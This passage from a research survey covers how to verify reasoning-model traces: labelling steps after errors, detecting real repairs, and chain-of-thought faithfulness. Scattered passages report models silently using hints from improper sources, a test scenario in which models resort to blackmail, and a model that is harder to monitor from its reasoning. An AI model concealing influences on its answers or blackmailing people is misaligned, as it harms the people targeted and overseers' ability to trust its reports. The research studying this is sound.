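| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases with a mention only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It was 38.7% when the hint was a professor's opinion and 62.7% when the hint was information from an improper source.

The exact shares are uncertain. The keywords included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are common in ordinary reasoning, so a long trace may contain them by chance. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. Because all of these answers were wrong, a good verifier could have rejected them without reading the trace. That would not work if the hint pointed to the right answer, because the answer would contain no error.

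A hint can also influence a trace without appearing in it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took traces for 40 questions in which a model had followed a hint but never mentioned it. They gave the model the same questions without the hint, along with opening sections of each trace of different lengths. Longer sections made the model more likely to choose the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A verifier that checks one step at a time could miss this bias because it is spread over many plausible steps.

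### Is an unfaithful trace worth reading?

One objection to reading traces is that a trace can also leave out what influenced the model's answer, so a clean trace is weak evidence. The reasons it does give may also be misleading. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail. Sentences planning the blackmail affected the decision more than sentences about self-preservation, which had almost no effect. A reader who accepted self-preservation as the motive would probably have misunderstood what drove the decision.

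To show how far the objection holds, the table gives the probability that an answer relied on a shortcut when its trace doesn't mention one. It assumes that one in ten answers relies on a shortcut and that models never mention a shortcut they didn't use.

| How often models disclose a shortcut they used | Chance of a shortcut after a clean trace |
|---|---|
| 25%, the low rate from Anthropic's study | 7.7% |
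| 88%, the rate in Young's traces | 1.3% |

At the lower rate, a clean trace reduces the chance only from 10% to 7.7%, so the objection is largely right about clean traces. It is wrong about traces that mention a shortcut, because a mention is a good reason to investigate, even though a model sometimes mentions a hint and then rejects it. In Young's cases, reading only the answers would have revealed a mention 33% of the time, and reading the traces as well would have raised that to 88%.

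The disclosure rate can also change between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that others are less able to detect misconduct from its reasoning.

Faithfulness matters less when the goal is to find errors. A false claim in a trace is false whether or not it influenced the answer, and anyone who wants to train on the trace needs to know about it.

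### Checking the solution against the trace

The following check compares the two texts in both directions:

1. Verify the solution by itself, and reject it if it contains an error.
2. List the solution's claims, including its assumptions and any facts it borrows. Look for support for each one in the trace. If the model revised a result, use the latest version.
3. If the trace contradicts a claim, find out which text is right. If the trace contains no support, verify the claim separately. It may still be true, since models sometimes add reasoning when they write the solution.
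4. List the doubts in the trace and look for a reason that settles each one. "Yes, that looks right" doesn't count. A doubt about an abandoned branch needs no answer unless it also affects the solution.
5. Ask the model to resolve any doubt that remains, and verify its response.
6. Note any hint, leaked answer or other shortcut that the solution omits.

Suppose a trace for the counting problem reads: "50 + 20 − 10 = 60, which leaves 40. Does the range include 100? Anyway, the note in the prompt also gives 40." The final solution contains only the calculation.

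| Item | Finding | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 integers are divisible by 2 or 5 | The trace supports it | Nothing |
| 40 are divisible by neither | The trace supports it | Nothing |
| "Does the range include 100?" | The model dropped the question | Settle it: 100 is divisible by 2 and 5, so the count is 40 either way |
| The note that gives the answer | The solution omits it | Accept the answer, tell the overseer and leave the example out of the training data |

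The check requires the full trace, because a provider's summary may leave out the question about 100 or the note. A critic model doing these steps may overlook things even with the full trace. Such a critic is worth testing before use, by planting doubts and hints in some traces and counting how many it finds.

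## Labelling steps so that a repair counts

Even a large verifier needs training labels that continue past the first error to learn the difference between a repair and an empty check. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that step verifiers did particularly badly on traces that recover from a mistake. Increasing the size of the underlying model from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made them worse, possibly because larger models learn the first-error assumption more thoroughly.

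### Two rules for the steps after an error

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang and colleagues use two rules to label the steps that follow a mistake:

- *Error propagation*: a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or starting a new approach.
- *Error cessation*: a step is right if it corrects the earlier error or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

Here are the resulting labels for the two traces that count the integers from 1 to 100 divisible by neither 2 nor 5:

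| Trace | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which repairs the error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, which contains an empty check | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Step 4 subtracts correctly, but it gets a 0 because it uses the false total of 70. Step 5 of trace A finds the double count, and steps 6 and 7 use the corrected total. In trace B, step 5 accepts the false total and step 6 bases the answer on it. The labels now differ from step 5 onwards, where the traces differ.

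Real traces are messier. In one from Yang and colleagues, a model has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. The table condenses the trace and gives the labels o1 assigned.

| Step | What the model does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Lists the distances and times and explains how to calculate speed | 1 |
| 5 | Calculates Evelyn's speed as 3.6, and Briana's as 4/2.5 = 0.625 | 0 |
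| 6 | Calculates the other three speeds and ranks Carla second | 0 |
| 7 | "Double-checks" by repeating the same speeds and ranking | 0 |
| 8 | Rechecks the calculations, with 2.5/4 = 0.625 for Briana | 0 |
| 9 | Notices that 4/2.5 is 1.6 and ranks Briana second | 1 |
| 10–11 | Confirms the ranking and answers "Briana" | 1 |

Steps 7, 8 and 9 all begin with "Wait", but only step 9 finds the mistake. Step 8 is easy to mislabel because its equation is true, but it divides time by distance, so the result isn't a speed.

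### From raw traces to a trained verifier

Reasoning models don't mark where one step ends and the next begins, and splitting a trace at every blank line separates sentences that belong together. Yang and colleagues dealt with this before labelling anything:

1. They took about 2,000 published traces and replaced every line break with a space.
2. A language model divided the text again. It kept related sentences together, gave each step a distinct piece of reasoning, and limited the number and length of the steps.
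3. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these traces, so that it would write new ones with the steps already marked.
4. o1 read the new traces and gave each step a 0 or a 1, with a short reason.
5. They trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on the labels.

On MATH500, the 500-problem test set from MATH, the average trace has about 13 steps and 5,400 tokens, or roughly 400 tokens per step, so one label often covers several claims. Step 6 of the runners example includes three speeds that don't depend on Briana's, but the whole step gets a 0 because the ranking depends on hers.

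o1 received the correct answer along with the problem and the trace. Its instructions were to look for a mistake in the step itself and, if there was none, to apply the two rules. A third rule covered the last step, which was right if the answer matched the correct one and wrong otherwise.

People with university degrees checked the labels on a set of test traces, counting a label as accurate only if both the verdict and the reason were acceptable. o1's labels were accurate 96.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The checkers could see each model's verdict and explanation, which may have made them more inclined to agree. Even at 96.3% accuracy, only about 61% of 13-step traces would have every label right if mistakes were independent.

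The full dataset contains 1.7 million samples, apparently one for each labelled step. The problems come from the MATH training set and from AIME competitions between 1983 and 2023. The verifier is unusual only in its labels. It has the standard form, so it scores each step without using later ones.

This gives the labeller information that the verifier lacks. When o1 labels step 5 of the runners example, its input includes step 9, where the model corrects Briana's speed. The verifier has to detect the mistake at step 5 without that correction.

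### A verifier that catches wrong steps

On 800 test solutions, the new verifier reached an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.768 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Precision is the share of passed steps that are correct, and recall is the share of correct steps that the verifier passes. This F1 favors lenient verifiers, so it understates the improvement.

The verifier that Yang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data is an extreme case, with a recall of 0.994 and a precision of 0.613. If 600 out of 1,000 steps are correct, it passes 596 of them but also about 377 of the 400 wrong ones. Its F1 is still 0.758, even though it labels nearly every step as correct.

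The same calculation for the other verifiers gives:

| Verifier | F1 | Correct steps passed, of 600 | Wrong steps caught, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0.828 | 484 | 315 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.768 | 583 | 63 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 0.758 | 578 | 75 |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd data | 0.758 | 596 | 23 |
| Math-Shepherd, published version | 0.523 | 226 | 364 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.512 | 211 | 386 |

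The new verifier catches about five times as many wrong steps as Qwen's, but it also rejects 116 correct steps, compared with 17 for Qwen's. The exact numbers depend on assuming that 60% of the steps are correct. The true share can't be much higher, or the Math-Shepherd-trained verifier would have passed more steps than there were. If it were 50%, the new verifier would still catch far more of the wrong steps, 86% compared with 37% for the Math-Shepherd-trained one.

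### Choosing among complete traces

Yang and colleagues also tested best-of-64, scoring each trace by its last step, so a low score for an error that the model later repairs doesn't count against the trace. On MATH500, the new verifier chose a correct answer for 81.6% of the problems, 19 problems more than the next best, the published Math-Shepherd verifier (77.8%). On 675 problems from OlympiadBench, it led with 51.0%, about 35 problems more than Qwen's verifier (45.8%). On the easy GSM8K problems, it was slightly behind three other verifiers, with 95.0% against their 95.4%.

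The AIME results are much less certain. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and the new verifier's 26.7% means it got eight right, the same as the published Math-Shepherd verifier. Yang and colleagues report that their verifier's lead over the average of the others grows with trace length, from 0.4 points on GSM8K to 8.0 on AIME24. But 8.0 points on AIME24 is between two and three problems. They also limited the verifier's training sequences to 10,240 tokens, while the average AIME24 trace has almost 13,000.

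A separate AIME24 test is more encouraging because the traces came from another model, a small one trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For each problem, the verifiers chose among ten traces, at most two of them correct. The new verifier chose correctly for 16 problems when the researchers cut the traces at reflection words such as "wait", and for 15 when they cut them at blank lines. Qwen's verifier chose correctly for 11 and 10. The new verifier therefore doesn't seem to depend on traces being cut at reflection words.

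In a comparison that used many more problems, Yang and colleagues gave nearly a million solution steps both o1 labels and Monte Carlo labels, then trained a verifier on each set of labels. When choosing among 64 solutions by the Qwen model to each MATH500 problem, the verifier trained on o1 labels picked a correct answer 78.6% of the time, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels 76.0%. With solutions by a Llama model, the results were 51.8% and 43.6%. The Monte Carlo labels came from continuations by the Qwen model, so it makes sense that they were less useful for the Llama model's solutions.

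A verifier based on a 14-billion-parameter model reportedly reached 96.4% on MATH, compared with 81.6% for the 7-billion version. The 96.4% may be a misprint, because the larger model improved the result on OlympiadBench by less than three points.

### Better labels or just more of them?

Labelling past the first error produces more labels from the same traces. To find out whether this alone explains the improvement, Yang and colleagues trained three verifiers:

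- one on all the labels
- one on the same traces, but only up to the first error
- one on labels up to the first error, with extra traces to make up for the missing labels

The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems for which each verifier chose a correct answer.

| Solutions per problem | All labels | Up to first error, same traces | Up to first error, extra traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 77.0 |
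| 16 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| 32 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| 64 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With the same traces, the additional labels always helped, though by as little as one problem out of 500. With the amount of labelling matched, they won at 8 solutions, lost at 16 and 32, and tied at 64. (The 79.2% is lower than the main verifier's 81.6%, probably because this experiment used less training data.)

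On AIME24, the verifier trained on all labels picked a correct solution from 64 candidates for seven of the 30 problems. Of the other two verifiers, the one trained on the same traces did so for six problems, and the one trained on extra traces did so for five. Extra training data should not make a verifier worse, so a difference of one or two problems is probably noise.

On this evidence, a label after the first error is about as useful as any other label. It may still take less work to get, because o1 reads the whole trace anyway and labelling more of its steps reduces the need to find new traces. The tie is surprising because one would expect a verifier trained only up to the first error to do worse. It rarely sees the last step of a trace with a wrong answer, and this test depends entirely on last-step scores.

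The experiment also doesn't measure how well the verifiers judge steps after an error, the measurement that matters most for repairs. It compares how often they choose the right answer, but the three verifiers could do that equally often and still differ widely in how well they judge those later steps.

### o1 labelled the training data and helped label the test

Yang and colleagues trained their verifier on o1's labels, then tested how well it judged single steps against labels that combined o1's verdicts with manual annotation. If o1 repeatedly makes a mistake that the annotators also miss, the verifier scores higher by copying it. The other verifiers learned from different labels, so they don't have this advantage.

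A verifier trained only up to the first error was also never trained to label a step that uses the false total of 70, yet the test scores it by the propagation rule. Part of the gap in F1 may therefore measure familiarity with the rule rather than skill at finding errors.

The best-of-64 results don't have this problem because they depend on known answers. A fairer test of single steps would use labels from people who hadn't seen o1's verdicts, and would report results separately for steps before and after the first error.

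### Using a repair as evidence against an earlier step

A later repair can also improve Monte Carlo labels. Xie and colleagues use *reflection-aware label correction*, a filter for continuations that succeed by fixing the step under test.

For each continuation k from a step, let aₖ be 1 if it reaches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. A judge model then reads the problem, the earlier steps, the step in question and any successful continuation. Let cₖ be 1 if the judge finds that the continuation corrected a flaw in that step, and 0 otherwise. The usual hard label is the maximum of the aₖ. The corrected label is

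label = max over k of aₖ(1 − cₖ)

so at least one continuation has to succeed without correcting the step. Suppose that three of eight continuations from step 3 of the counting problem reach 40, and that all three do so by noticing the double count. The usual label is 1, but the corrected label is 0. Step 2, which says that there are 20 multiples of 5, keeps its 1. Some continuations from there may also make and fix the counting mistake, but that has nothing to do with step 2, and the judge's instructions tell it to ignore unrelated corrections.

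The label for step 4 is less clear. The step subtracts 70 from 100, and a successful continuation replaces its result with 40. But the mistake came from step 3, and the instructions refer to a flaw that "originated in or was caused by" the current step. A judge that takes this literally could leave step 4 with a 1. The propagation rule gives it a 0 without anyone having to decide which step caused the mistake.

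The labels from the general 7-billion-parameter completer had an F1 of 0.521 against the human labels in PRM800K. The F1 rose to 0.685 with a judge of the same size and to 0.709 with a judge twice as large.

Verifiers trained on the corrected labels also found more errors. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier located the first error rose from 21.5% to 41.9%. It accepted about as many correct solutions as before, so it hadn't simply become stricter. On the harder Omni-MATH part, the share rose from 12.9% to 20.8%. In best-of-8 selection with a 14-billion-parameter solver, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7%, still below the 75.8% achieved by majority vote.

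The correction only removes undeserved 1s. A correct step can still get a 0 if every continuation fails for some other reason. To fix these labels, Xie and colleagues trained a verifier and had it score its own training data. If a score differed from the label by more than 0.3, the score became the new label. For example, a correct step labelled 0 that scored 0.9 was relabelled 0.9. They then retrained the verifier and repeated the process with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. This method raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 44.3 to 57.4, but it can't fix a wrong label that the verifier agrees with.

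These gains are in locating the first error in ordinary solutions. Xie and colleagues did not test whether their verifier recognises repairs in long traces. Their method also runs a judge on top of Monte Carlo labelling, which already takes a lot of computation. o1 can label a whole trace in one pass, but it has to be good enough to judge every step directly.

### Later work

*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same two rules to find good steps in traces with wrong answers. A step counted as correct only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged it correct and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter verifier scored it above 0.6. Training worked better with these combined labels than with labels from either model alone.

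In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) added a third label, neutral, for exploratory steps. They trained a verifier for agents that analyse data by writing and running code. Such an agent may guess a column name, get an error message and then look up the correct name. Existing verifiers tended to penalise the failed guess heavily, even though it helped the agent learn what was in the file. The neutral label separates such steps from correct steps and from mistakes that the agent can't recover from.

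The verifier has 4 billion parameters and was trained on just over 7,000 examples. Using it to select among several attempts improved results by 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.28% on DABStep, both data-analysis benchmarks. The verifier can also run code to check intermediate results, so the labels may account for only part of this improvement.

A neutral label could also suit an abandoned branch in a mathematical trace, such as a test of a few fractions that yields nothing useful. It would be less suitable for the false total of 70, which the model states as a fact and then uses. A failed attempt in code often produces an error message immediately, but a false total does not.

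### Hard cases

Many researchers still stop labelling at the first error because the steps after it are ambiguous to label, as in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) also discards the later steps. It describes a model that drops a pair of brackets from a logical expression and then simplifies the altered expression correctly. The propagation rule marks the steps after the dropped brackets wrong, but other cases remain difficult. The table uses invented variations on the counting problem.

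| Case | What the model writes | Label under the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right result, wrong reason | "Multiples of 10 aren't divisible by 5, so take off 10. That leaves 60." | 0 |
| Partial repair | "I counted the multiples of 10 twice. There are 9 of them, so the total is 61." | 0 |
| Correct result changed to a wrong one | After reaching 40: "I should take off the 10 twice. 50 + 20 − 20 = 50, so 50 are divisible by neither." | 0 |
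| True step that doesn't use the error | After the false total: "There are 10 multiples of 10." | Unclear |
| Last step after two errors cancel out | After "100 − 70 = 40": "The answer is 40." | Unclear |

A *right result with a wrong reason* gets a 0 because the step contains a logical error. The next step, "So 40 are divisible by neither," is harder to label because it uses the number 60, which is correct, but the trace has given no valid reason for it. If the labels are for checking proofs, it should also get a 0 until the model supplies a valid reason. If they are for estimating whether the answer is right, a 1 is more useful.

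A step's label should also depend on what a bad reason is used to support. In step 9 of the runners example, the model rejects 0.625 because "2.5 should not be greater than 4", which makes little sense. But it then correctly calculates 4/2.5 = 1.6. The new speed doesn't depend on the reason for doubting the old one, so o1's label of 1 is reasonable.

When a *partial repair* identifies an error correctly but corrects it wrongly, the two parts are best labelled separately. For example, "I counted the multiples of 10 twice" should get a 1, and the incorrect count that follows, "There are 9 of them", should get a 0. A single 0 for both wouldn't teach the verifier that the diagnosis was correct. If a trace contains two errors and a step fixes only one, the fix should get a 1, and later steps that use the other error should still get a 0. The labeller has to track which errors remain, because the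 1 for the fix could otherwise suggest that all earlier steps are correct.

When a model *changes a correct result to a wrong one*, the earlier correct steps keep their 1s, while the false correction and any steps that build on it get 0s. A geometry trace that Yang and colleagues use to illustrate step-cutting has a real example of a model dismissing a correct doubt. Corner C of a triangle ABC lies on a 120-degree arc between A and B. The model calculates the angle at C as 60 degrees, doubts this, and then decides that 60 was right. The angle is actually 120 degrees, half of the remaining 240-degree arc. A labeller who rewarded every expression of doubt, or every decision to keep an earlier result, would label this passage wrongly.

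The same trace shows why a *true step that doesn't use the error* is hard to label. After the mistake about the angle, the model correctly calculates the circle's radius without using the 60 degrees. Under the published definition of error propagation, the radius step isn't wrong, because it doesn't build on the mistake. But under o1's stricter instructions, any step after an error gets a 0 unless it corrects the error or introduces a new idea, so the label depends on whether calculating the radius counts as a new idea.

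*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about audio recordings, uses a clearer convention. A step after an error is labelled wrong if it uses the error to reach a conclusion, and right if it is valid on its own and doesn't strengthen the false conclusion. If a model falsely claims to hear a dog bark and then chooses an answer because of it, the choice is labelled wrong. The benchmark also gives the later step the same error type as the original error, so that one misheard sound isn't also counted as a logic error. For the counting problem, this convention labels "There are 10 multiples of 10" 1 and "100 − 70 = 30" 0.

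Labellers can avoid much of the ambiguity by recording separately whether each step is valid by itself and whether it uses an error that the model hasn't repaired. Step 4 of the counting problem is valid by itself but uses such an error, while the statement about multiples of 10 is valid and doesn't use one. Anyone training a verifier can combine the two labels later to suit the verifier's purpose.

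When *two errors cancel out*, the rules for o1 conflict. "The answer is 40" builds on the false subtraction 100 − 70 = 40, so error propagation gives it a 0. But it is the last step and matches the correct answer, so the third rule gives it a 1. If o1 follows the third rule, the verifier learns to give a high last-step score to a trace with two unrepaired errors, and best-of-64 relies on that score. Labelling the last step by its reasoning, and recording separately whether the answer matches, would remove the conflict.

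## Checking whether every error was repaired

A list of step scores doesn't show whether the answer still depends on an error. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model works out the chance of drawing a water card from a Pokémon collection. The owner starts with 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14. The model adds the 14 but doesn't subtract the 8, and gets 104 instead of 96. An automatic risk score rises to 0.473 at this step and is back at 0.000 by the final answer, although the model never corrects the total. The arithmetic in the later steps is correct apart from using the wrong total, and their scores look just like scores after a repair.

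Cheung and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only the steps before the first one whose risk score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on labelled traces so that, on average, the kept part contains an error no more than a chosen percentage of the time, such as 5%. A person or another model reviews the rest. This is safe, but even when it works as intended, it would keep only steps 1 and 2 of trace A in the counting problem and discard the repair along with the error. To give credit for the repair, a verifier has to find out which claims the answer uses.

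### Tracing the answer back to the question

The following procedure looks for standing errors:

1. List the claims in the trace in the model's own words. If a step makes several claims, list them separately.
2. Link each claim to the earlier claims it uses. A link means that the claim needs the earlier one to be true.
3. Mark a claim as an error if it doesn't follow from the question, known facts and the claims it uses.
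4. For each error, look for a later claim that corrects or replaces it. Keep both versions in the list.
5. Start from the answer and collect the claims it uses, then the claims those use, and so on back to the question.
6. Report every error in this collection as a standing error.

If A is the set of claims collected in step 5, including the answer, and E is the set of errors from step 3, the standing errors are

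S = A ∩ E

and the trace passes if S is empty. The search for corrections in step 4 helps to explain the verdict but doesn't decide it. A trace can contain a perfect correction and still fail because the answer uses the old claim.

Here is the list for trace A of the counting problem:

| Claim | Uses | Error? | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 50 multiples of 2 | The question | No | |
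| 2. There are 20 multiples of 5 | The question | No | |
| 3. 70 are divisible by 2 or 5 | 1, 2 | Yes | 6 |
| 4. 30 are divisible by neither | 3 | No | 7 |
| 5. The sum counts the 10 multiples of 10 twice | The question | No | |
| 6. 60 are divisible by 2 or 5 | 1, 2, 5 | No | |
| 7. 40 are divisible by neither | 6 | No | |

The answer in step 7 uses step 6, which uses steps 1, 2 and 5. Steps 3 and 4 drop out, so the error in step 3 doesn't affect the answer and the trace passes. Step 4 is false, but the procedure doesn't mark it as an error because the subtraction is valid and the fault lies in step 3. (The error propagation rule from the previous section would label both steps wrong.)

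In trace B, the answer in step 6 repeats step 4, which uses step 3, which uses steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is in the collection, so it is a standing error. The empty check in step 5 doesn't change this, even if the verifier counts it as support for the answer, because it uses step 4 and so leads back to the same error.

Step 5 of trace A refers to step 3 only to correct it, so the two steps are not linked. Step 3 claims that 50 + 20 = 70, which is true, and that 70 integers are divisible by 2 or 5, which is false. The model may have got the 60 in step 6 by subtracting 10 from 70, which needs only the true claim. A verifier that links numbers instead of claims would link step 6 to the error and reject this sound trace.

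A model can also remove an error without finding it. Suppose after step 4 it counts again by last digit. An integer divisible by neither 2 nor 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which gives four in every ten and 40 in total. If the model then answers 40, its answer relies on the new count and doesn't depend on steps 1 to 4, even though the trace doesn't explain what was wrong with the 70.

### The weakest-link idea on a graph

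This way of looking at repairs comes from an appendix to *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, in which Jia and colleagues replace the chain of steps with a *reasoning state*, a graph G whose nodes are premises, intermediate conclusions and the final answer. An arrow from one node to another means that the second follows from the first. They set y(G) = 1 if any node is false or doesn't follow from the nodes that point to it, and y(G) = 0 otherwise. Then

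if G₁ ⊆ G₂, then y(G₂) ≥ y(G₁)

Without reflection, each reasoning step only adds to the graph, so the inequality is the same as the earlier rule for prefixes. A reflection can also change or delete nodes. When it does, the earlier graph is no longer part of the later one, and the inequality doesn't apply.

If we read step 5 of trace A as retracting claim 3 and everything that depends on it, y can fall from 1 to 0 at that step without breaking any rule. In trace B, y stays at 1 from step 3 onwards.

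Jia and colleagues suggest using this with a verifier trained only on ordinary solutions. After each step, they would build the current graph, write it out as a linear solution without the retracted parts, and have the verifier estimate the probability that it contains an error. A lower estimate than before would mean that the step improved the reasoning, and a higher one that it introduced an error or made one worse. At the end of trace A, the verifier would receive only claims 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, which form the kind of argument it was trained on.

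Jia and colleagues say that their verifier "could in principle" be extended this way, but their experiments use ordinary solutions. The appendix gives no method for turning a trace into a graph, which is the hard part. Another problem is that y(G) counts errors anywhere in the current graph. Models often drop an approach without saying that it was wrong, so a false claim in an abandoned branch could remain in the graph and count against a sound answer. Tracing back from the answer avoids this problem because the answer doesn't depend on the abandoned branch.

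### Tools that come close

Several recent papers have language models turn reasoning into graphs, with instructions that cover parts of the procedure. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) has a model list, for each step, the earlier steps whose conclusions it uses directly, and give each link a confidence between 0 and 1. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) tells the model not to solve the problem again or correct mistakes, and uses a program to copy the original text into each node. If the model silently changed 70 to 60, it would hide the error the verifier is looking for.

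*Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) deals with false starts by requiring the graph to end at the trace's final conclusion. The model may consult the final solution only to identify the answer, not to fill in missing reasoning.

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro picks a minimal set of steps that is sufficient to derive the answer. This is close to tracing back, but a set of steps can be sufficient without being the one the model used. For example, if a trace reaches 40 once by a sound count and once by a faulty one, the minimal set could consist of the sound count even if the model took its answer from the faulty one. The minimal set is good enough for someone who wants to trust the answer, but less useful for someone who wants to know how the model got there.

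The closest working system is described in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It was built to reward models in training, mainly agents that act in several steps. A language model reads each completed trace once and marks where the agent meets, breaks or repairs each condition of the task. In one example, an agent has to buy a lotion with a certain size, scent and price. The size and scent conditions depend on having the right product, but the price condition doesn't. When the agent picks a body wash, size and scent lose some credit while price keeps its full credit. Size and scent regain full credit when the agent goes back to the lotion.

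The system separates admitting an error from fixing it. A repair cancels the break, but the condition doesn't count as met again until a step establishes it. In trace A, step 5 would cancel the false total and step 6 would establish the new one. A trace that stopped after "I counted the multiples of 10 twice" would get no credit for the total.

However, the system reduces credit gradually, which doesn't suit a pass-or-fail verdict. A condition d links away from the nearest broken one keeps e^(−λd) of its credit, where λ controls how fast credit shrinks with distance. With λ = 1, a condition keeps 37% at one link away and 14% at two. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a second error closer to a condition can therefore raise that condition's credit. For a verifier, an answer that depends on an unrepaired error lacks support, however many links lie between them. The system's automatic checks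 also cover only the format of the annotations, not whether a repair fixes the error.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, analysed full-length traces from ten reasoning models. They collected 16 traces for each question from a set of mathematics competition problems and from GPQA-Diamond. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a graph and marked each node as a successful or failed attempt. The *failed-step fraction* is the share of nodes marked as failed. When they compared traces for the same question, traces with a lower fraction were more often correct. This held for all ten models on both sets of questions, and the fraction predicted correct answers more consistently than the length of the trace or the share of the trace spent on reviewing.

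But "failed" here means abandoned, not incorrect. Feng and colleagues point out that a trace with a wrong answer can have no failed nodes, even when Claude can recognize that the answer is wrong. Steps 3 and 4 of trace A would probably count as failed, which would give it a fraction of 2/7, or 0.29. Trace B has no abandoned steps, so its fraction is 0 and it looks better than trace A. The fraction is a useful statistical warning that a model is struggling, but it can't show whether an error remains uncorrected.

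### Telling a repair from a show of checking

A model's wording is a poor guide to whether it repaired an error. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to find backtracking, and its list of signs includes "But", "Wait" and "Hmm" as well as actual corrections. The empty check in trace B also begins with "Wait". *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the model to explicitly update or abandon an earlier claim because of new evidence or a logical mismatch, and then change direction. Yet one of its examples is "Hold on, let me re-read the problem", which may not lead to any correction.

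It is more reliable to look at what the passage does to the argument. Four questions help:

- Does it identify a particular earlier claim, or replace the approach that contained it?
- Does it add something new, such as a reason or a second method?
- Is the new claim right?
- Do the later steps use it?

A model that only writes "Yes, that looks right" fails the first question. In the runners example from the previous section, the model "double-checked" by repeating the same speeds, so it fails the second. A model that notices the double count but subtracts 9 instead of 10 fails the third, and one that gets 60 but still answers 30 fails the fourth.

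A check can be real even if it leaves the answer unchanged, since there may be nothing to repair. If a model has already reached 40, counting again by last digit doesn't change the answer but gives it independent support. The same check in trace B would have contradicted the 30. A changed answer doesn't prove that an error was repaired, because the new answer may be wrong or may come from a second error.

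A quick way to test a passage that claims to fix something is to delete it and see whether the argument changes. Trace A's answer has no support without steps 5 and 6, but deleting step 5 from trace B doesn't change the argument.

### How often reflection repairs an error

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often models change their answers. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model then found every line that contained a *candidate answer*, a possible answer to the question. People checked 426 of these candidates and accepted 94%. Kang and colleagues treated everything up to the first candidate as forward reasoning and everything after it as reflection, then compared each candidate with the next one.

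The candidate answers in Trace A are 30 and then 40, so the trace changes from a wrong answer to the right one. Both candidates in Trace B are 30, so its reflection confirms a wrong answer.

Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. This is consistent with DeltaBench, where a large share of the reflections were useless.

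The 2% understates how often reflection repairs a wrong answer, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. The paper's accuracy figures give a better idea. Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time and its final answers 84.7% of the time, so reflection fixed a net 19% of its wrong first answers. For the other seven models, the share was between 7% and 17%. Accuracy gains reached 8.6 percentage points on OlympiadBench but never exceeded 2.1 on AIME24, where one of the eight models gained nothing and another got slightly worse.

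This method misses any repair made before the first candidate answer. If the model in trace A had noticed the double count right after step 3, its first candidate would have been 40, and the method would have counted no repair. The method can also count a repair when the original error remains. If a model first answers 30 and then "corrects" its subtraction to 100 − 70 = 40, its answer changes from wrong to right, but it is still using the false total of 70.

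Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, asked which behaviours go with right answers. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces from 15 open models, about half of them reasoning models. Some read only text and others also read images. For each behaviour b, the researchers calculated its *lift*:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

The table gives some of the results in percentage points:

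| Behaviour | Text models | Models that also read images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +72.2 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Testing hypotheses | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | −16.1 |

Reasoning models corrected themselves, tested hypotheses and expressed uncertainty much more often than ordinary models, but none of these behaviours had a high lift. Their confidence matched their reasoning no better than ordinary models' confidence did. The lift for confidence may be inflated because GPT-4o had the correct answer while labelling the traces and could have been more likely to label confidence as justified when the answer was right.

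Self-correction has a modest lift partly because a model that corrects itself has usually made a mistake first. But among traces in which GPT-4o detected at least one failure, those with self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often. Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight traces from one small reasoning model on each of 250 problems. Traces with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often, while expressing uncertainty made almost no difference. These comparisons don't prove that the corrections caused the right answers.

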